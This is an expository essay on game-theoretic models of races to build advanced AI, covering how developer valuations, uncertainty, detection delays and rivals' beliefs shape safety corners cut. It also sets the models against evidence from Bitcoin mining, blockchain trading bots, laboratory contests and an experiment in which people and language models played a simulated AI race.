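In Polborn's model, every player uses its technology, whether or not it wins. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its own version. Looser restrictions make that version stronger in a Tullock contest, but a catastrophe strikes everyone if the loosest version passes an unknown danger point. A player that is stricter than the loosest can relax its restrictions to that level without adding any danger, so the risk of catastrophe gives it no reason to hold back. So in every equilibrium without randomizing, all players choose the same restrictions, however differently they weigh victory against catastrophe.

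The player that values winning most determines how loose those restrictions can be, because it is the first to gain by loosening them further. Suppose a catastrophe is 10 times as bad as winning is good for one player, 100 times for a second and 1,000 times for a third. If the exponent is 3 and the danger rises steadily as restrictions loosen, the safest equilibrium has a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. Without the first player, that chance would be 0.7 percent. There is always another equilibrium in which nobody restricts anything, because no player can make the world safer by being careful alone.

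The table compares races between two competitors with races among five. For Polborn's model, it lists the safest equilibrium, assuming a catastrophe is 10 times as bad as winning is good for the player that values winning most.

| Model | Two competitors | Five competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, enmity 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 60% |
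| Polborn, exponent 3 | 7% | 4% |
| Polborn, exponent 30 | 42% | 32% |

The models differ on the effect of adding competitors because they make different assumptions about when carelessness causes harm. In the first, a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins, which becomes less likely as teams are added. In the second, the most careless player endangers itself whether or not it wins, and the advantage it gains from carelessness shrinks as players are added. The first assumption suits a race that ends with a single dominant AI, and the second suits a market in which several companies release powerful systems.

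Every player takes part in Polborn's contest too, because loosening restrictions costs no money. Polborn notes that if players had to pay for a stronger technology, those that valued winning much less might choose a weaker one than the rest. Differences in valuation would then matter again, as they do in the basic race.

### Developers who think they are safer

The harm cancels only if a catastrophe is equally likely whoever wins, and developers may not believe that. Let q be the chance of catastrophe that a developer expects from its own AI and q′ the average chance it expects from its rivals', weighted by their speeds. Its valuation is then

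(1 − q)w + (q′ − q)h.

Suppose J values a safe win at 30, the harm from a catastrophe is 1,000, and J no longer minds which developer wins if the outcome is safe. If J expects a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from every developer, its valuation of winning is 27. If it puts its own chance at 5 percent and its rivals' at 10 percent, its valuation rises to 78.5. If it instead puts its own chance at 15 percent, its valuation falls to −24.5, and it would rather lose even if racing were free.

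Tan calls the added term the "saviour premium." In the suicide region example, a player that thinks its own AI is safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.6 would rather lead than follow, even if AGI were worth nothing. The developers who worry most about catastrophe can therefore have the strongest reason to race. Tan interprets public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman this way. Amodei, for instance, has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards.

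Every developer can believe it is safer than its rivals, though they can't all be right. If D, E and J each expect a 5 percent chance of catastrophe if they win and 10 percent if a rival does, their valuations are 145, 126 and 78.5, and all three race, at a total speed of 72.5. If they all expected 10 percent whoever won, the harm would cancel out of their valuations, and only D and E would race, at a total speed of 40. When each thinks itself safer, raising the harm from 1,000 to 10,000 increases the three developers' total speed to about 377.

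J might be right that its AI is safer, however. Suppose its AI really has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the others' have 10 percent, while D and E believe that everyone's AI is equally dangerous. J then wins 32 percent of the time, and its entry lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 10 to 8.4 percent. It also shortens the expected wait from 2.5 years to 1.9. If the hurry raises every AI's chance of causing a catastrophe by more than about 1.6 percentage points, J's entry does more harm than good.

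Fear that a rival's AI will cause an accident is also different from fear that it will work as intended and give the rival too much power. OpenAI's founders mostly wrote about the second fear, because they were worried about a dictatorship, which would need an AI that obeys. If Google could prove that its AI was safe, a developer that feared an accident would have less reason to race, but one that feared Google's power would have slightly more.

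## Races with unknown rivals and races watched as they run

A developer can't easily find out how much its rivals fear one another or how safe they think their own AI is. In the races described so far, every developer knows how much the others value being first. Without that knowledge, some developers join races they should avoid, and others stay out of races they could benefit from. Most of these races also end after each developer chooses its speed once. When developers can watch one another's progress, one that has fallen behind may quit.

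### Deciding to race without knowing the rivals

Suppose a developer with valuation v doesn't know Y, the total speed of the others. For any given Y, its first bit of speed adds 1/Y per unit to its chance of winning. It therefore takes part if

v · (average of 1/Y) > 1,

where the average runs over all the values Y might have, weighted by how likely they are. If Y is certain to be 50, the developer needs a valuation above 50. If Y is equally likely to be 20 or 80, its average is still 50, but a valuation above 32 is enough. Uncertainty makes entry easier here, because the first attempts gain more from slow rivals than they lose from fast ones.

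A developer needs a lot of information to work out that average. Gallice (2014), in *Rent-seeking contests with private valuations*, assumes that each contestant knows only its own valuation, the number of contestants, n, and the average valuation, v̄, perhaps from an expert's published estimate. It then treats every rival as an average contestant who believes that everyone else is average too. Such rivals would have a total speed of

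T = ((n − 1)/n)² · v̄.

The developer takes part if its valuation is above T, and it then chooses a speed of √(Tv) − T. Since T is always below the average valuation, v̄, developers with above-average valuations always race. Those below the average may stay out if they face too many rivals. If the average is 60, H, with a valuation of 20, would race against one rival, because T is 15, but not against two, because T rises to 26.7.

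The table applies Gallice's rule to developers D to H, whose valuations of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 average 60. It also shows what happens if they all believe the average is some other figure.

| Average they believe in | Threshold (T) | Who races | Total speed | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19.2 | D, E, F, G, H | 68.3 | 1.5 years |
| 60 | 38.4 | D, E, F, G | 51.0 | 2.0 years |
| 100 | 64.0 | D, E | 23.6 | 4.2 years |

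With the correct average, the race is almost exactly as fast as when the valuations were known. But G now takes part and loses about 0.17 on average, because its rivals are faster than average rivals would be. An exaggerated average slows the race by more than half. Gallice suggests that whoever runs a contest could publish selected statistics to influence who competes. In this example, a report that overstated what AI is worth to the industry would have a large effect.

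Gallice also finds that no contestant spends more than a quarter of its valuation. A developer with valuation v that expects to win with probability p spends v · p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half, where it equals v/4. The same limit applies when valuations are known, and D, which wins 49 percent of the time in the basic race, spends almost that much.

These results are approximate because they treat every rival as average. *Rent-seeking Contests under Symmetric and Asymmetric Information* (Wasser 2010) studies the exact equilibrium, in which contestants know how likely each possible rival is and allow for all of them. The limit of a quarter still holds there, but the entry cutoff may not. In a lottery contest where all the developers look alike to one another in advance and follow the same strategy, every developer races, however low its valuation. If developers below some cutoff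 stayed out, there would be some chance that all of a developer's rivals had stayed out, in which case the smallest effort would be certain to win. Developers below the cutoff would therefore want to enter.

A cutoff returns if at least one keen rival is sure to race, or if racing has a fixed cost. Both conditions are likely in AI, so Gallice's threshold is a better guide to AI races than the exact result for identical strangers.

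Secrecy may affect who joins a race more than it affects the race's pace. In Wasser's numerical examples with two contestants, keeping costs private instead of known to everyone can raise or lower average effort, but by less than 1 percent.

### When a small lead is enough

In the basic race, past attempts don't make the next one more likely to succeed, so nobody can be ahead. Suppose instead that a developer must prepare for a year, at a cost of 40. After that it makes an average of one attempt a year and keeps paying 40 a year until somebody wins. Two developers, A and B, each value winning at 100. Each can see what the other is doing, and a developer that quits can't return.

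Either developer could expect to gain 20 if it raced alone, because the second phase is worth 60 and preparing costs 40. If both start together and neither quits, the second phase is worth only 30 to each, so each expects to lose 10.

Now suppose A can start one month before B can. As a developer prepares, its remaining cost shrinks, until it would rather stay than quit even if its rival stays too. A reaches this point a little over two months after it starts. B would reach it almost five months after A starts. Between those times, A is sure to stay and B would lose money by staying, so B would quit. B foresees this, so it never starts. Yet if both had stayed to the end, B would have won 46 percent of the time.

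Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, prove the same result for two identical firms whose chance of success rises steadily with experience. If one firm could profit alone but two could not, any head start, however short, keeps the second firm out.

A higher valuation can make up for a late start, because a developer that values winning more reaches the point where it is sure to stay in the race sooner. If B valued winning at more than about 117, it would reach that point before A, and A would give up. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the winner likewise depends on a combination of valuations, discount rates, efficiency and distance from the finish, and it often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. A race between two eager developers can therefore be as slow as development by one developer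 without a rival.

### Getting ahead from behind

B stays out because it can't overtake A while both are preparing. Suppose instead that preparation depends on a breakthrough that takes a year on average but can come at any moment, and that the costs are the same as before. Now both developers start, and each expects to gain 10. When one makes the breakthrough, the other quits, because it would lose 5 on average by going on. A month's head start hardly matters, since A has only an 8 percent chance of making the breakthrough before B begins. The expected wait falls from 2 years to 1.5.

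In the races that Fudenberg and colleagues model, a follower stays in only if it has a chance of becoming the favorite, which they call leapfrogging. A chance of winning is not enough. If AI progress comes mainly from steadily accumulated computing power and data, a small visible lead could be enough to make the other developers drop out, but if it depends on ideas that anyone might have next, those behind have a reason to continue.

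Secrecy also permits leapfrogging. In another of their models, a firm can take one step a month, or two steps at more than twice the cost, and it sees its rival's progress only afterward. A firm that is two steps behind quits. A firm that is one step behind sometimes quits and sometimes takes two steps, hoping that the leader is taking only one.

Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 5 and two cost 15, and the leader is one step from the finish. The leader rushes 70 percent of the time, and the follower quits 80 percent of the time. With a prize of 200, these figures rise to 85 and 90 percent. Fudenberg and colleagues write that a larger prize raises the follower's expected effort, but in this example that effort falls because the leader rushes more often. The larger prize does lengthen the part of the race in which a follower one step behind still competes. As the firms learn of each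 other's steps more quickly, the outcome approaches the one in which any lead is decisive.

A developer that falls behind may also slow down without quitting. In a 1987 model, Harris and Vickers divided the race into a series of smaller contests. Suppose A and B each value the prize at 100, and the first to win two lottery contests gets it. If A wins the first, winning the second would bring A the prize, worth 100, while losing would lead to an even third contest, worth 25 to each developer. A therefore values winning the second contest at 75. B values it at 25, because winning would only take B to the third contest. As a result, A wins the second contest three times in four, even though the two developers started out equal.

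B would have to value the prize at 200, twice as much as A does, to have even odds in the second contest. It would still win the race only one time in three. Experimenters have tested whether people who fall behind give up in this way.

### Showing rivals what one can do

Developers can also learn about one another's capabilities before the race starts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams give up safety to go faster, this knowledge can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the risk is 19 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 23 percent when each knows both. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both are completely safe.

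When both capabilities are known, the more capable team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to full safety. At an enmity of 0.5, a team with a lead of 0.5 takes no risks, while a team with a lead of 0.1 builds an AI with an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. Openness about capabilities therefore reduces the risk when one team is far ahead but greatly increases it when the teams are close. With an enmity of only 0.2, the reduction outweighs the increase, and openness lowers the overall risk from 12 percent to 10 percent.

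Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best performance always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If a state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety level, its chance of winning is

e^(mk) / (sum of e^(mk) over both states),

where m measures decisiveness. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, open capabilities are more dangerous than secret ones only when m is above 6. At that level, a state in an even race that gives up a tenth of full safety raises its chance of winning from 50 to 65 percent.

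Luck makes openness less dangerous because, when capabilities are public, the worst risks come from states that know they are nearly tied. These states cut corners on safety because a tiny lead decides the race, and they quickly stop once luck makes a tiny lead less decisive. When capabilities are secret, much of the danger comes from weak states that suspect they are behind, and a little more luck changes their behavior less.

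Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which either the winner's or the loser's technology can cause a disaster. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both are less careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams with an enmity of 1 and unknown capabilities between 0 and 1 face a 50 percent risk of disaster. That risk rises to 75 percent if the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's.

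Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They argue that the boast might have discouraged the Americans if the Soviets had proved it.

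The example fits the model only loosely. The Americans thought they were far behind, which in the open version of the model is a reason to hold back. If they had been shown real missiles and still raced, the case could have been evidence against the model. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, suggests that whether a laggard holds back depends on how hostile its rival is. It finds that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

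### Two firms that choose when to stop

In *Racing to Ruin* (August 2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two identical firms that are already racing. Each firm's technology advances at a steady pace until the firm stops for good. Its profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The more advanced of the two technologies determines the danger of a disaster, which would end both firms' profits forever. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning.

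A firm that keeps developing its technology a little longer raises all its future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. It therefore wants to stop when the yearly risk of that loss exceeds the percentage by which another year's progress would raise its profit, holding its rival's technology fixed.

That percentage depends on where the rival is. Suppose profit grows by 5 percent a year with a firm's own technology, and a firm that gets one year ahead of an equal rival raises its market share from 50 to 52.5 percent. A firm level with its rival then gains about 10 percent a year by advancing alone. If the danger starts at 1 percent a year and grows by 22 percent a year, it reaches 10 percent after 11.5 years. The technology goes no further than this. Either firm can end the race by stopping there, because the other sees it stop and no longer wants to go on alone.

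The lower bound is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. Such a firm already has most of the market, so it gains less from going further. In the example, it would stop after 10.2 years, with a 28 percent chance that disaster has struck by then, compared with 36 percent at the upper bound. In every equilibrium, the leading technology ends up between the two bounds.

Fiercer competition raises the upper bound. If a one-year lead increased a firm's market share to 57 percent, the upper bound would be 15 years, with a 61 percent chance of disaster along the way.

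These bounds assume that each firm notices at once when the other stops. If noticing takes time, the firm that stops first loses ground while the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh examine a case in which disaster comes after an average of one year of racing, and both firms would like to stop immediately if the other did. Racing forever is an equilibrium if a stop goes unnoticed for more than 15 years on average. With faster detection, the firms stop, but each would prefer to stop second. When detection is fast enough, they overshoot the upper bound by about as long as the delay in noticing.

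Doubt about the rival does more damage than slow detection. Suppose each firm thinks that its rival may be a type that never stops. In the same example, with an average detection time of two years, there are three zones of trust:

- If a firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below 9 percent, both race until disaster strikes, in every equilibrium.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, willing firms may all stop at once or may all race forever, depending on what they expect of each other.
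- Above 17 percent, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because it pays to stop first and hope that the rival follows. Two willing firms may still fail to stop, but at 50 percent trust the chance of this is at most about 4 percent.

Faster detection helps a firm that stops first, since its rival can follow sooner. But it also means a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, which undermines a plan to stop together. If trust is about 8 percent, the firms can stop together when detection takes more than 2.3 years. When it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they always race to disaster. When it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

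The middle zone exists only if detection is slow or the danger is extreme. It disappears, for example, if detection takes three months, the danger is 20 percent a year, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 10 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 5 percent, and future profits count for 10 percent less each year. A firm would then stop first if it thought its rival was at least 17 percent likely to follow.

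### If the two firms were unequal

Fudenberg and Koh's firms are identical, so their model does not show what happens when one firm values being ahead more than the other. Doubling one firm's profit at every level of technology would change nothing, because its possible gain from going on and its possible loss would both double. Only the gain relative to current profit matters. If another year's progress would add 10 to either firm's annual profit, but one firm already earns 100 and the other 20, the first would want to stop when the danger reached 10 percent a year, and the second only at 50 percent.

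The cautious firm can then no longer end the race by stopping. If it stopped at 10 percent, its rival would carry on and the danger would continue. Only the leading technology adds danger, so the cautious firm can keep level with its rival without making a disaster more likely. It has little reason to drop out unless doing so would make the rival stop much sooner. The firm with less to lose therefore largely determines how far the technology goes. Among AI developers, that could be a company with little revenue from its existing models.

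Inequality could also shorten the standoff over who stops first. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, studies contests in which the prize goes to whoever holds out longer. If there is even a tiny chance that a player will fight forever, the player that seems weaker in advance almost always gives up at once, even though it may value the prize more. Two firms that both wanted to stop might then spend less time waiting for each other, as long as they agreed on which was weaker.

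## Tests in Bitcoin mining, blockchain trading and the laboratory

These models' predictions about who enters and who drops out are hard to test on advanced AI, because there is only one race to build it and nobody outside the developers knows how much each values being first. Bitcoin miners, however, run something close to the basic race every ten minutes, and in laboratory contests experimenters can set the valuations themselves.

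### Miners as racing developers

Bitcoin is a digital currency with a shared record of all payments. Miners compete to add the next batch of payments, or block, to the record by solving a puzzle. Nobody knows a faster way to solve it than guessing at random. The first miner to succeed receives new coins and fees, and then everyone starts on the next block. A miner's *hash rate* is the number of guesses its machines make per second. Its chance of winning a block is its share of the total hash rate, as in the lottery contest.

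The prize is worth the same amount of money to every miner, but some miners pay more per guess because their electricity is more expensive or their machines are older. A miner with half the costs of another therefore behaves like a developer who values winning twice as much. The participation threshold becomes an upper limit on costs. A miner takes part if a unit of hash rate costs it less than the average reward per unit, which is the total reward divided by the total hash rate.

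Miners can apply this rule without knowing their rivals' costs because the total hash rate is public, but AI developers have no comparable figure.

In the example from Arnosti and Weinberg where only seven miners take part, the miner with the lowest costs has 43 percent of the total hash rate and the seventh has 0.6 percent, although nobody's costs are more than twice the lowest.

Real mining looked similarly lopsided in November 2018, when four mining pools found more than half of all blocks and six found more than three quarters, according to Arnosti and Weinberg. But a pool is a group of miners who share their winnings. The participants in the model are the owners of the machines, and a pool's manager doesn't own all of the machines in it. Arnosti and Weinberg also cite a 2017 study by Hileman and Rauchs, which estimated that eleven large mining organizations controlled over half of the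 world's hash rate. In the seven-miner example, the top two have two thirds. The real-world figures are years old, and mining may be more or less concentrated now.

### Limits on cheap electricity

In *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies*, Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah (2021) argue that earlier models make mining look more concentrated than it is. If twenty miners are active in the basic race, the least efficient can have costs at most about 5 percent above the average of all twenty. Real miners' costs are unlikely to be so similar, because electricity prices vary so much from place to place.

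According to figures that Capponi and colleagues collected, miners together earned about $20 million a day between January 2020 and April 2021, with a total hash rate of 120 million units, where a unit is a trillion guesses per second. Each unit therefore earned about 17 cents a day. Electricity for one of the most efficient machines on sale cost about 3.5 cents per unit a day at the price large miners typically paid. In the basic race, a miner with those costs would have 79 percent of the total hash rate, far more than any miner was known to have. Including the price of the machines would narrow the gap in costs and lower this share, but probably not by enough to match the shares miners were known to have.

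Capponi and colleagues' explanation is that no miner can buy unlimited amounts of cheap electricity. In their model, a miner with hash rate h pays

c·h + γh²/2,

so each further unit costs more than the last, and a higher γ means a tighter limit. The rule for taking part stays the same, because the first unit still costs c. But the most efficient miners stop expanding sooner, which keeps the total hash rate lower and leaves room for miners with higher costs.

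With twenty miners and evenly spaced costs, the lowest-cost miner's share in this model is 10 percent instead of 79 percent. That makes the explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it, because Capponi and colleagues chose γ to reproduce the hash rate they observed.

A change in the reward is a better test. In the basic race, halving the prize halves every contestant's speed and the same contestants still take part, but with capacity limits the weakest can drop out. Suppose developers D to H compete for a prize of 100, and their first unit of speed costs 1, 1.25, 1.67, 2.5 and 5, which gives them their usual valuations. If each further unit costs a developer 0.05 more than the last, instead of the same amount, total speed falls from 51.1 to 36.4 and G joins the race, winning 5 percent of the time. If the prize then falls to 50, G drops out and total speed falls by 44 percent.

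Bitcoin's protocol halved the reward for each new block in 2020, and many smaller and less efficient mining farms shut down. The basic race can't explain this, but capacity limits or fixed costs can. With fixed costs, a farm that no longer earns enough to pay its rent will close even if its machines still earn enough to cover their electricity. Capponi and colleagues also find that Bitcoin's total hash rate rises less than in proportion to the reward, which fits capacity limits better than fixed costs. In a survey they cite, small miners worried most about a sudden price drop, while large miners worried most about competition.

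In Capponi and colleagues' model, investment in new machines can also bring in more miners, and it raises the shares of smaller ones. A miner with inefficient machines gains more by replacing them than a miner whose machines are already nearly the best, so investment makes miners' costs more equal.

AI developers may face similar limits if the leaders can't get all the chips and electricity they want. A shortage that holds back D and E would help F and G stay in the race, unless it holds back F and G even more.

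Mining provides evidence on who takes part in a race and how much they spend, but much less on how much sooner that spending brings a result. Bitcoin's protocol makes the puzzle harder when the total hash rate rises and easier when it falls, so that a new block takes ten minutes on average. If all miners doubled their hash rate, blocks would soon arrive no faster than before, whereas a technology doesn't become harder to build because more developers are working on it.

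The race for each block also matters little on its own, because a miner that loses has another chance ten minutes later, and pools turn these chances into a steady income. A miner can therefore consider only its average gain, as the model assumes. A company that stakes everything on one race to build advanced AI may also have to consider the risk of losing.

### Orders sent before the event is visible

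Cryptocurrency traders compete in another race with random attempts. On some networks, their bots can't detect an event that moves a price, such as another trader's large purchase, in time to respond, so the traders have them send orders in advance and hope that one arrives just after it. Mazorra and colleagues cite measurements from networks built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, where most such orders fail but the few that succeed earn a lot.

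Mazorra and colleagues prove that traders would not send orders at a constant random rate, so a race can involve random attempts and still differ from the basic race. In the only equilibrium in which identical traders all behave alike, each trader picks the time of its first order at random, and that time determines when it sends all its later orders.

In this equilibrium, every trader expects to gain exactly nothing. The expected total number of orders is between

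value/cost − 1 and value/cost.

If the opportunity is worth 20 times the cost of an order, the traders together send between 19 and 20 orders on average. Adding traders barely changes this total. Its upper limit is 19.95 orders with two traders and about 19.3 with ten, and Mazorra and colleagues' numerical results suggest that the total itself falls slightly.

Two traders therefore waste at least 95 percent of what the opportunity is worth, whereas two identical developers in the lottery contest would together spend only half of the prize. The traders waste more because a small change in timing can be decisive, as a small lead is in an all-pay auction. An order that arrives just before a rival's takes nearly all of the rival's chances of winning.

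Whether a trader takes part depends on the cost of an order. With two traders, both always send at least one order if an order costs less than about 37 percent of what the opportunity is worth. If it costs 50 percent of that value, each trader stays out 31 percent of the time and otherwise sends a single order in the second half of the period.

These results are predictions, and the many failed orders that real bots send support them only in a general way. The results also cover only identical traders. Mazorra and colleagues leave traders with different costs or valuations to future work, and they note that even with identical traders there are other equilibria in which some stay inactive. Their theory can't yet predict which traders would stay out.

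Traders can also compete by paying for faster connections. *Shared Sequencing and Latency Competition as a Noisy Contest* (Mamageishvili and Schlegel, 2023) studies two identical traders whose arrival times depend on both investment and luck. Suppose it costs s² to gain s units of speed, and the difference in the traders' luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a trade is worth 10, each trader invests about 4 and expects to gain about 1. If it is worth 15, the same calculation would have each invest about 9 for an even chance at 15, so either would do better to invest nothing.

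So both traders can invest the formula's amount only if the trade is worth less than about 12.6. Mamageishvili and Schlegel instead give this figure as a minimum and conclude that neither trader invests when the trade is worth less. That can't be right with these costs, because the first small gain in speed costs almost nothing and improves a trader's chances.

### Who enters a laboratory contest

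In a typical laboratory contest, people receive some money and decide how much of it to spend on a chance of winning a prize. They usually spend more than the equilibrium amount, and their total spending is often more than the prize is worth, especially in early rounds. The theory is better at predicting the direction of changes. For example, people generally spend more when the prize is larger, and stronger contestants tend to discourage weaker ones. When people know only how much they themselves value the prize, those who value it little often bid nothing, while those who value it highly bid too much.

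Overspending affects who should take part. D and E alone would run at a total speed of 44.4, which is slow enough for F to join. If both spent 35 percent too much, their total would be about 60 and F would gain nothing by entering. Low participation in an experiment can therefore be a sensible response to others' overspending.

*An Experimental Analysis of Rent Seeking under Varying Competitive Conditions* (Anderson and Stafford, 2003) reports the experiment closest to a race between unequal developers. The experiment tested Gradstein's 1995 model by varying the number of players, their costs and whether they had to pay an entry fee. Players first chose whether to enter, and those who did competed in a Tullock contest.

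As predicted, fewer people took part when costs were unequal or there was an entry fee, but overall participation was much lower than predicted. Spending rose with the number of competitors and fell when there was an entry fee. Contrary to Gradstein's model, unequal costs did not generally reduce spending. This result is less of a problem for the basic race, in which inequality can raise total speed by changing who takes part.

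In *Endogenous entry in contests*, Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2012) gave people a choice between entering a contest and taking an outside option. A larger prize attracted more entrants and more spending, as predicted. The two choices were also predicted to pay the same, but entrants earned more than the outside option when the prize was large and less when it was small.

So when the prize was large, too few people entered given how much the entrants spent. Overspending can't explain this, because it would have lowered the entrants' earnings. People can gain considerably by entering a contest that others avoid. For example, with a prize of 100 and an outside return of 4, if four people entered instead of five and each spent the equilibrium amount, each would earn 6.25.

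In other experiments with entry fees, however, more people entered than the theory predicts. A forecast based on the participation threshold could therefore be too high or too low. Experiments offer more support for the theory's predictions about what makes participation rise or fall.

One reason may be that contestants near the threshold lose very little by making a mistake. When D, E and F run at 51.1, G should stay out, but it would lose only about 0.2 by running at speed 1. People in a laboratory may not notice such a small loss, or may happily accept it for a chance to win. H is far below the threshold and would lose about 0.6 at the same speed, so experiments can test the rule more easily with very weak contestants.

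People also drop out when they should compete. Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista ran contests in which one person invested first and the other responded. Participants followed simple rules of thumb more closely than they followed the theory. First movers invested half of their valuation of the prize on average, and second movers often dropped out, however much they valued it.

In a lottery contest between two people who both value the prize at 100, the first should invest 25 and the second should match it. Even if the first invests 50, the second should still invest about 21. But if the second values the prize at only 50, the first should invest exactly 50 and the second should stay out. So the same rules of thumb can look like good strategy when valuations are very unequal and like a mistake when they are equal.

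*All-pay contests with unordered cost asymmetry* (2025), which includes a laboratory experiment, offers some evidence on barring contestants. Reducing their number helped the stronger ones and lowered the organizer's revenue. This doesn't contradict the exclusion principle, which concerns barring only the keenest contestant.

Repeated losses can also drive people out. In winner-take-all contests, people who have lost more often tend to spend less, and some stop spending altogether. This happens faster in larger groups, where each person loses more often. But in the models, a loss changes contestants' behavior only if it puts them further behind or reveals something about their rivals.

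### People playing an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 340 people complete an online game in pairs. Each person played a company developing a technology and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points per round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

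The company ahead at the end won 100 points, or each company won 50 if they tied. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Players could not opt out of this race. A player who didn't want to race could only choose Safe every time, which still moved the company forward and paid at least 0.6 points a round. Both players also competed for the same prize. The experiment therefore can't test the participation threshold, but it can test how people respond to a rival who is ahead.

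The prize makes even a little Unsafe development very tempting. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always choose Safe expect 59 points each. If one switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins the race and expects about 99 points, even after accounting for a 10 percent chance of a setback. But if both choose Unsafe in every round, each expects only about 7 points.

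Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no difference. They had also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured before the game, to predict their choices, but the attitudes did not. They later added the 10 percent condition, and people chose Unsafe somewhat more often there than at the higher risks. One figure caption states the reverse, but the regression estimates and model indicate that people chose Unsafe more often at 10 percent.

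The other findings come from analyses not planned in advance. The clearest is that players copied their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe roughly doubled if the rival had chosen it in the previous round.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This estimate was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first choice in the game. After a round in which a player chose Unsafe, the estimates suggest that players who were ahead were instead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

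One likely reason for the mixed result is that choosing Unsafe puts a player ahead. People inclined to choose Unsafe are therefore more likely to be leading, which can hide any effect of falling behind.

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that players who trailed were afraid of falling behind, but the rules alone could produce the same behavior. In the game, only a company that wins or ties can suffer a setback, so a player who is sure to lose can choose Unsafe at no risk and collect the extra 1.4 points each round. The leader has the most to lose, and so the best reason to be careful. In real AI development, an accident could hurt a trailing company as badly as the leader.

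The rules also explain why nobody gave up the way a follower does in Harris and Vickers's series of contests. A follower in that model saves money by slowing down, but under these rules it would earn less.

### Language models playing the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play the same game and compared their choices with those of the people in the original experiment. The table shows how often the players chose Unsafe in the first five rounds and which part of the game best predicted their choices.

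| Player | Chose Unsafe | Best predictor of choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | how far ahead or behind it was |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | the rival's previous choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | the maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | no single one |
| People | 56% | the rival's previous choice |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | the maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | the maximum risk |

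GPT-5.4-nano was about as likely as people to choose Unsafe, but its choices depended much less on what its rival had done. People differed from one another more than copies of the same model did. For instance, Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. A simulation that used one model for every developer would therefore miss much of the variation among people.

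When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as willing to take risks instead of cautious, the models also chose Unsafe more often, by 50 to 98 percentage points depending on the model. People's measured willingness to take risks, however, had almost no relation to their choices.

A model may also choose a legal move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoffs only 17 percent. The models in the table may understand the game better, but their choices alone don't show whether they do.

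Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model became steadily more or less careful as the number of players grew. The payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more rivals.

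In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the instructions described a risk-taking executive, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50 percent) than when leading (63 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect the pattern reversed because frequent Unsafe choices had put those players in the lead.

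## The number of AI developers and the pace of development

Developers in the real race to build advanced AI have to guess at the prize and the number of competitors, whereas everyone in an experiment knows both. Company accounts now give some idea of what it costs to compete and what a developer in second place earns.

### Who is racing in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are at the frontier, and their closest followers are only months behind. The order changes often. In *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Axios put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, but warned that the lead could be brief, particularly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, that by the third quarter Anthropic had struggled relative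 to OpenAI and others.

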